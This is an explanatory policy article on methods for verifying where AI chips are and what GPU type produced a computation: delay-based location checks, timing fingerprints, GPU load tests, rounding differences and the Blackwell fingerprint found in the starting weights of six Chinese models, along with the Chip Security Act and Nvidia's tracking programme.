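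The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and inspections abroad. Burga, a policy researcher interviewed for AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. With a remote check, it could identify which chips to investigate.

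### Measuring distance by delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring delays over satellite positioning to check where a chip is. Satellite positioning is a poor method because the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

A trusted server in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

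*D* = *c* × (*t*ᵣ − *t*ₚ)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, *t*ᵣ is the total response time and *t*ₚ is the time the chip spends computing its answer. The result is halved because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose a landmark in Seoul gets the chip's answer after 4.5 milliseconds, and the chip took 1 millisecond to compute it. That leaves 3.5 milliseconds for the signal to travel there and back. Since the signal can't travel faster than light, the chip is at most 525 km away, so it can't be in Qingdao, China, which is about 600 km from Seoul. With several landmarks, each one gives a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them.

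A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it deliberately, the network may have been slow, and internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS describes a packet that would travel 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times farther away.

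IAPS estimated from experiments with real network delays that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm a truthfully reported chip location more than half the time. Using the speed of light in fibre would reduce these failures, but a radio or satellite link could then carry signals faster than the assumed speed.

IAPS estimates that the method has an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the placement of landmarks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, puts the error at about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a best case of about 20 miles (32 km). An error of that size is usually small enough to identify the country, except near a border.

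### Keys that identify the chip

The delay shows how far away the answering device is, but not which device it is. The usual solution is an attestation key, a secret number stored on the chip. The landmark sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

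This works only while the key stays on the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could move the chip abroad and leave another device in its place to sign responses. The landmark would still receive valid signatures with the right delay, so the check would not detect the move.

Tee and Happel consider this a realistic danger because Nvidia didn't design its Confidential Compute system, which holds the keys, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access. But each chip has its own key, so unless a single flaw exposed many keys, an attacker would have to extract them one by one. That might be worthwhile for a government, but probably not for a reseller trying to move thousands of chips quickly.

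### Replacing the key with a fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its behaviour instead, so that there is no stored key to extract:

1. Before a chip is sold, a trusted party runs the fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and records the results.
2. After the sale, a trusted server periodically sends the chip a seed that it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program and returns its fingerprint.
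4. The server checks that the fingerprint matches the registered one and that it arrived in time.

The H200 counter race was built as a first candidate for a fingerprinting program that could help check where a chip is. It picked the right card out of 24 in 98.8 percent of single runs, but it was not tested in a location check.

The proposal still depends on a secret, but moves it to the verifier's records. Anyone who stole those records would know the correct answers for all the unused seeds, whereas a verifier using an attestation key can publish the public key without helping an attacker.

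Registration would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would use about 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the H200 test, registering one chip would take about 1.7 hours, and registering 100,000 chips would take about 168,000 hours of GPU time. Chips already in use can no longer be registered before sale. Inspectors could register them on site, but only if they could first identify each chip by other means.

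Nobody has tested whether the fingerprint still identifies a chip after shipping or years of use. If 1 percent of checks wrongly rejected the right chip, checking 100,000 chips once would produce 1,000 false alarms.

### Three seconds is a long time for light

Checking a chip's location also requires knowing how long the chip spends computing. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, enough for a round trip to a point 150 km away, so every millisecond of uncertainty about the computing time adds 150 km of uncertainty about the distance.

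The H200 program takes about 2.9 seconds. Tee and Happel don't report how much that time varies, but if it varied by 1 percent, the 29 milliseconds would correspond to 4,350 km. This table compares the H200 program with a hypothetical one that takes 50 milliseconds:

| Uncertainty in computing time | Uncertainty in distance, 2.9-second program | Uncertainty in distance, 50-millisecond program |
|---|---|---|
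| 0.12% | 522 km | 9 km |
| 0.44% | 1,914 km | 33 km |
| 1% | 4,350 km | 75 km |
| 5% | 21,750 km | 375 km |

The two smallest percentages are the typical differences between repeated runs that Sinha and colleagues measured on V100s in two computing clusters. Those runs used a different program on an older card, so they are only a rough guide. Even if an H200 varied as little between runs as the V100s in the steadier cluster, the uncertainty would be more than 500 km, nearly the distance from Seoul to Qingdao.

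Random variation is the easier part of the problem. The server could repeat the check several times, take the fastest reply time and subtract the shortest time the chip needs to finish. Occasional slow runs would then not affect the result, though each repetition would use up another seed.

Repetition doesn't help if the owner can make the program run faster than the server's timing check allows for. Tee and Happel warn that an adversary might do this by optimising the program or raising the chip's clock speed. The time saved could hide the extra travel time from a distant location. Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart, so saving 5 percent of 2.9 seconds could in principle hide a move to anywhere in the world.

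A shorter program would reduce both problems. LockedApart's races on phones took only about 50 milliseconds, but they were much less accurate than the H200 program, and shortening the H200 race would probably make it less accurate too. The alternative is to keep the long program's computing time extremely steady. To keep the uncertainty below 150 km, the server's estimate of that time would have to be accurate to within 0.034 percent, a margin that must also cover any speed-up an adversary might achieve.

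The server could also measure the distance separately, with a quick exchange of messages before or after the fingerprinting run. But it would then need proof that the same chip had done both. Otherwise, a nearby device could answer the messages while the real chip produced the fingerprint thousands of kilometres away. A key could link the two steps, but someone who extracted the key could also fake that link. The fingerprint would then prove only that the chip was still running somewhere.

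A better design might split the fingerprint into many short races, each with its own seed and deadline. A nearby device standing in for a distant chip would have to fetch each answer from that chip, and the delay would make it miss the deadline. Nobody has built this for a GPU, and it is unclear whether such short races would carry enough information. The time to start each race and return its result would also have to be predictable.

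### What CSET recommends and what Nvidia uses

The main methods now under discussion for checking a chip's location don't use timing fingerprints. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends delay measurements, backed up by physical inspections when something looks wrong. CSET judged only these two methods to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning, inventory software and inspections by video or mail each failed at least one of those standards.

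CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements did. CSET suggests letting companies try different approaches before BIS makes any of them compulsory. It wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company that sells chips would have a conflict of interest.

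On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expanded compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

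Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain how Fleet Intelligence works. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses communication delays and telemetry, the status data that servers report about themselves. These are network delays, not differences in speed between a GPU's execution units. Nvidia already runs a remote attestation service, so Fleet Intelligence may well identify chips by their keys, but neither source confirms this. There is no evidence that it uses timing fingerprints.

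### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of location check. Representative Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

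Lawmakers then moved the proposal into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers had yet to hold final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

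The March version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that delay measurements are one of several options and the department could choose on-site audits instead. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so owners would have time to hide evidence.

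The definition covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms, so it may include a timing fingerprint. But the March text also requires that techniques already be feasible when the act becomes law. That would be hard to show for a method tested on 24 cards without measuring location.

### Cost, privacy and security

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated federal spending under the March bill at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That figure excludes spending by chip makers and their customers. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

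In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which weakens the industry's objection to delay measurements but not to fingerprints.

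Customers may worry that a tracking system could also spy on their work or shut down their chips. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software needn't be a backdoor, because the owner could control it, it could work openly, and it would run separately from the customer's computations.

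That is a good answer for a system that only exchanges short signed messages, but it is less convincing for a fingerprint, because the owner would have to run the verifier's program on all the chip's execution units for several seconds. Keeping some programs secret, as Tee and Happel suggest, would also make it harder for owners to inspect the code in advance. The customer's own work might have to pause during each check, and in a large training job, one paused GPU can delay many others.

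Suspicion alone could hurt American chip sales. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) notes that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in mid-2025 over alleged location tracking in its H20 chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the broader question of whether built-in controls would damage trust in US technology. Supporters expect location checks to help trade instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials could approve more exports if they could check where chips went.

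### What a location check would achieve

No location check can physically stop a chip from crossing a border, and a smuggler could disconnect the chip from the verifier's servers. The missing replies would alert officials, who could investigate the original buyer, but the chip might keep working. A more secure way of identifying chips, by key or by fingerprint, helps only when someone wants a smuggled chip to appear to be in its approved location.

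Feldgoise told Tavenner that the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling networks, not to prevent all smuggling. Location checks would provide leads and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding them, though nobody can say how many would give up. IAPS similarly defends an imperfect system by comparing it to a spam filter, which is useful for catching crude attempts even if it misses sophisticated ones. This is a reasonable argument for starting with keys and delay measurements, which could catch careless smugglers now, while researchers find out whether fingerprints can resist more capable ones.

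Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. The US Commerce Department has introduced separate rules on remote access to GPU servers, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

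## Identifying the type of GPU behind a computation

A chip in its approved location could still be doing work its owner hasn't disclosed, so verifiers may want to know how busy a GPU is, or what type of GPU ran a finished computation. Timing tests can help while the GPU is still running, but for finished work, researchers have to rely on the numbers the computation left behind.

### Timing a GPU that nobody trusts

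*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to measure how heavily a GPU is being used when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in. The verifier can't rely on the GPU's own activity counters, because whoever controls the computer can reset or forge them. The researchers instead sent the GPU tasks and checked both the answers and the time they took. A GPU that is also running an AI model has fewer resources left for these tasks, so it completes them more slowly.

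They tried four tasks, which load different parts of the chip:

| Task | What the GPU has to do | What the task mainly loads |
|---|---|---|
| hash puzzle | try many inputs until one gives a result below a target | parallel threads and memory |
| delay function | square a large number again and again | ordinary arithmetic circuits |
| matrix puzzle | multiply large matrices | tensor cores |
| residency test | process a large block of data stored earlier | the GPU's own memory |

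A hash function turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it, so a GPU can solve a hash puzzle only by trial and error. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, but it may succeed on the first or need several times the average. On an Nvidia T4, 1,000 solving times followed the expected exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average.

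The delay function depends much less on luck. Starting from a number *x*₀, the GPU repeatedly calculates

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ² mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra execution units can't speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues therefore gave the T4 up to 256 chains at once, some with about a million steps each. The solving times varied far less than those of the hash puzzle and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

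The matrix puzzle uses tensor cores, the circuits in Nvidia's GPUs that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. On an H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier can check that *AB* = *C* without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random vector *r* and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Doing this with five random vectors takes about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. Rounding errors aside, a wrong answer would pass with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

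### Accepting or rejecting the average time

For these three tasks, the verifier sets a minimum rate *λ*, in completed rounds per second. It subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each round's time, averages the results over *R* rounds, and accepts the GPU if

(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*_R)/*R* ≤ 1/*λ*.

Suppose the GPU must average two seconds or less per round. Rounds of 0.4, 3.9 and 1.2 seconds average 1.8 seconds, so it passes. If the second round had taken 4.7 seconds, the average would have been 2.1 seconds and the GPU would have failed.

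Three rounds would be far too few with hash puzzles. If a GPU's true average time is 10 percent below the limit, the verifier needs about 310 rounds to reduce the GPU's chance of failing through bad luck to 2.5 percent. The delay function needs fewer rounds because its times vary little.

The published rule also has a loophole. The average includes only valid answers, so an owner could return an invalid answer whenever a puzzle was taking too long. A real verifier would have to count invalid and missing answers as failures.

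Running an AI model alongside the tests slowed them down. Monfared and colleagues tested the T4 while it was idle, while it ran a small language model that used about 2 GB of memory, and while it ran a larger one that used about 9 GB. The larger model delayed the hash puzzles more. On the H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzles more, because the models and the puzzles both needed the tensor cores.

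### Testing what is in the memory

In the residency test, the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner can't compress. It later sends a new random number at a moment the owner can't predict. The GPU has to combine this number with the stored data in a long hash calculation. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection.

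With 60 GB of data on an H100, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds in 550 measurements, and their times didn't overlap. The difference remained clear when the researchers ran the test remotely. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large for the card's memory, so part of the test data spilled into main memory and the answers slowed down.

The other three tasks ran continuously, drawing extra power, and the hash puzzles and delay functions noticeably slowed the AI model. The residency test used almost no extra power and barely affected the model's speed, but it permanently occupied 60 GB of memory. A standard H100 has 80 GB, and few customers who rent one for large models would accept losing 60 GB.

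Monfared and colleagues did not set formal limits for each GPU or calculate how often the tests would accept a cheat or reject an honest owner. The times they measured are far enough apart to be promising, but they come from only two types of GPU. An owner trying to evade the tests might also find ways to narrow the difference in times.

These tests narrow down the type of GPU only slightly. The time limit rules out types that are too slow, but a faster type can pass while spending part of its time on other work. The 60 GB of test data rules out cards with too little memory, such as the 16 GB T4, but many other types can hold it.

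### Rounding differences in results

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence of a GPU's type in the results of its calculations. GPUs store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

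Different types of GPU split a large sum among their units differently and may use different routines for it, so rounding can make their totals differ slightly. Cards of the same type running the same software normally round in the same way, so rounding identifies a GPU model rather than an individual card, as Monfared and colleagues state.

The fingerprinting program runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input, which it divides into batches in several ways. Each division makes Nvidia's software choose a different calculation routine. The program turns the small deviations in the results into a short identifier. It then uses the identifier to scramble the data for the residency test, so a GPU that calculates a different identifier should give a wrong answer.

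This wouldn't stop a determined cheat. The layers and the input are fixed, so every GPU of one model should produce the same identifier, and someone who had learned it could enter it on any other GPU. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not secure. Using a fresh input for each test would prevent this. The verifier wouldn't need to register each card, because it could calculate the right answer on any GPU of the claimed model. A genuine card could still fail after a software update, since changing one digit in the deviations produces an entirely different identifier.

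Many businesses pay for access to a language model on someone else's servers and can't see whether it runs on the advertised H100. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses rounding to try to infer the type of GPU and the software from only the inputs and the model's outputs. When the researchers had full access to the model, the method distinguished between types of GPU with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy.

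Software also affects the rounding, so a provider might change the apparent type of GPU by changing the software. The outputs can also vary when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, but users can make the model always pick the most probable one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the same question can still get different answers, even on the user's own hardware. A test therefore has to distinguish differences between types of GPU from the ordinary variation on one GPU.

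Rounding differences can build up during training, so two types of GPU can produce different final weights from the same data, in the same order, with the same random seed. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. In principle, an auditor could repeat the training on each type of GPU and see which result matched, but this would be very expensive for a large model. An analysis published in November 2026 used a clue from before the training began, which is much cheaper to check.

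### How starting weights depend on the GPU

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined publicly downloadable model weights in the group's report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The report concludes that six recent Chinese models started out on Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence.

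Before training, software gives each weight a pseudorandom starting value, calculated from a seed that the developer chooses. On GPUs, PyTorch, the most widely used software for training AI models, calculates these values with a formula called Philox.

A GPU fills in the weights with many threads at once. The seed gives each thread its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns placing them. In this invented example, these are the lists for one seed:

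| Thread | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

A GPU with three threads fills weights 1 to 3 with the first numbers of threads 1 to 3, then weights 4 to 6 with their second numbers, and so on. A GPU with four threads fills weights 1 to 4 in its first turn. The last row below shows what training might make of the weights from the three-thread GPU:

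| | Weight 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, three threads | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| start, four threads | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| after training | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Even with the same seed, the two GPUs generate different starting values for every weight after the third. To find out which GPU produced the trained weights, an investigator can multiply each trained weight by its starting value on each GPU and add up the results for that GPU. The total is 2.43 for the GPU with three threads and −0.25 for the one with four, so the three-thread GPU fits much better.

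Real GPUs use hundreds of thousands of threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the report's rule that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each SM when a model is large enough.

| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper generation) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell generation) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell generation) | 152 | 311,296 |

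The thread count can't identify an individual card, because all cards of a model have the same number of working SMs. It also can't distinguish a B200 from a B300, or an H100 from an H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

### What survives training

Training changes most of a language model's weights. The model has a row of weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the rows for entries that never occur in the training data can keep almost exactly their starting values. The other weights keep only a weak statistical relationship to their starting values.

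*SeedPrints* (2025) provides separate evidence that such traces last, though it doesn't test whether they reveal the type of GPU. An untrained model slightly prefers some words over others, depending on its random starting weights. In the experiments, these preferences remained measurable throughout training, even after later changes to the weights, so the method could show which starting weights a model came from.

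Even a very weak relationship is easy to detect across enough weights. If two lists of *n* numbers are unrelated, their correlation will usually be within about 1/√*n* of zero. The strength of a match with correlation *r*, measured in standard deviations (sigma), is therefore roughly

*z* = *r*√*n*.

A correlation of only 0.01 across 100 million weights would be a 100-sigma match, provided the weights are roughly independent.

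DePue didn't know which seeds the labs had used, so the search had to try many combinations of seed and thread count. Across about 6 trillion combinations, some would match fairly well by chance. For *N* independent trials, the best chance match should reach about √(2 ln *N*) sigma:

√(2 ln(6 × 10¹²)) = √(2 × 29.4) ≈ 7.7.

Unemployment Labs gives a figure of about 8. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20 sigma. A chance match of 49 sigma would take around 10⁵²¹ attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

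Owen says that, as a further safeguard, the researchers used only some of the weights in the search, then tested the winning combination on others without adjusting it. The second test involves only one combination for each model, so the trillions of earlier attempts can't have inflated its result.

### Checks on known models and real chips

Large sigma values don't show that the thread count has been interpreted correctly, so the report compares its readings with the hardware that developers had publicly named for 24 models. All 24 agreed. By the same cautious calculation as for the 24 H200s, the true accuracy could be as low as 86 percent, but mistakes are unlikely to be common. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra provides a useful check on the Blackwell readings, because Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of the training and the weights match 152 SMs.

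The method also doesn't identify every model as Blackwell. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and the model's published weights contained no Nvidia pattern.

Besides doing calculations, DePue generated starting weights on physical chips for two of the six models. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, while an H100 did not. A rented GB200 reproduced the pattern in Kimi K3.

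DePue has published selected rows and scripts for five models, so others can repeat the comparisons. Jones rightly notes that publishing code is not an independent replication. A replication would need the right software as well as the right chip, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee that the same seed will produce the same random numbers across versions and platforms. Using the wrong version would probably hide a real match rather than create a false one.

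### The six models

The six models came from four companies and appeared between April and November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release | SMs | Estimated GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | 148 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | 152 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | 148 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 152 | 2,000–3,000 |
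| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | 152 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | 152 | – |

These are not quite six independent findings. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may simply be K3 with some further training.

Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper. The change came between V3 and V4 for DeepSeek, between Kimi K2.5 and K3 for Moonshot, between M2.7 and M3 for MiniMax, and between Ling-3.0-flash and 3.1-flash for Ant Group. Most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which appeared six weeks before K3, comes from weights that match Hopper, but one small part matches a B200 or B300. A model can therefore contain parts that started on different types of GPU.

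DePue estimated the number of GPUs from the amount of arithmetic needed to train each model, not from the fingerprint. This amount was estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then divided by how much a Blackwell chip can do in two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) at 35 percent of its maximum speed. The same approach gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek has said it used 2,048. But the full range for V4-Flash is wide, from 250 to 4,500 chips, and all the estimates assume that each model was trained on the type of chip that created its starting weights.

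### Could the chips have been AMD's?

The report identifies one other explanation. The researchers confirmed by experiment that AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same patterns when set to use exactly 148 or 152 of its processing units.

Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes round differently in one step of the calculation of the starting values, which helped to test this explanation. Owen reports that the researchers found 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which the two makers' chips should give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which settles the question for that model. The test was inconclusive for the other five models.

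AMD is still an unlikely explanation for them, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. An AMD explanation would also change the political question little, since the United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China too.

### What the weights don't show

Creating a model's starting weights takes far less computing than training it, and a lab can do the two on different machines. A match with Blackwell therefore shows that the lab, or someone working for it, had access to at least a small number of these chips. It makes training on Blackwell more likely but doesn't prove it.

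The fingerprint is strong evidence about the starting weights but weaker evidence about the training, and DePue has not always kept to this distinction. The report says that the fingerprint supports the inference that the six models were trained on Blackwell chips "without proving" it, yet it also calls them "Blackwell-trained" in a summary of its findings. In a post quoted by PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue wrote of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the labs had built their newest models on these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also calls the evidence strong.

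As the report says, the weights also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of GPUs in Malaysia that comply fully with export rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Whether such an arrangement was legal for any of the six models would depend on the contract and the rules in force at the time.

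US officials had already claimed that two of the labs had access to Blackwell chips. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that the US government claimed in July that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The government published no technical evidence for either claim. The analysis of the weights makes both claims more believable because it relies on different evidence, but it can't show which chips Moonshot bought and which it rented.

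By early December, neither Nvidia nor any of the four labs appears to have publicly answered the analysis. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. That could be true even if all six readings are correct, because the labs might have used chips that Nvidia had sold to someone else.

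### Timing compared with evidence in the numbers

| | Timing tests | Rounding in outputs | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investigator needs | a GPU that will run the tasks | answers from the model, and preferably its weights | the published weights |
| When it works | while the chip is running | when the model answers, or later from saved outputs | any time after publication |
| What it can reveal | current speed, load and available memory | GPU type and software | GPU type at the start |

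Timing requires the cooperation of whoever controls the chip. If the owner disconnects the chip, the verifier learns nothing more, and the verifier can't time a job that has already finished. Published weights remain available even if the developer withdraws them, because other people have copies. DePue could still recover the Hopper pattern from DeepSeek-V3's weights almost two years after the model's release.

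However, only developers who publish their weights leave this evidence. Many leading models are available only as online services. An outsider can query such a model and look for rounding differences, but these would reveal the type of GPU running it now, not the type the developer trained it on.

Timing tests can also use a new task each time, so an owner can't prepare the answer in advance. A developer who knows that weights can reveal the GPU, however, can prepare for that method. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, about 18 billion billion in all, so if a lab picked one at random, a search of 6 trillion combinations would have at most a one in three million chance of including it. A lab could also create the starting weights on an older GPU, or write software that places the numbers as a Hopper chip would.

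Labs had little reason to take such precautions before November 2026, so any of the six patterns is less likely to be a deliberate fake. A developer with something to hide is also unlikely to have imitated a restricted chip. In future models, a match with Blackwell will still be informative, but a match with Hopper, or no match, will be weaker evidence that the developer had nothing newer.
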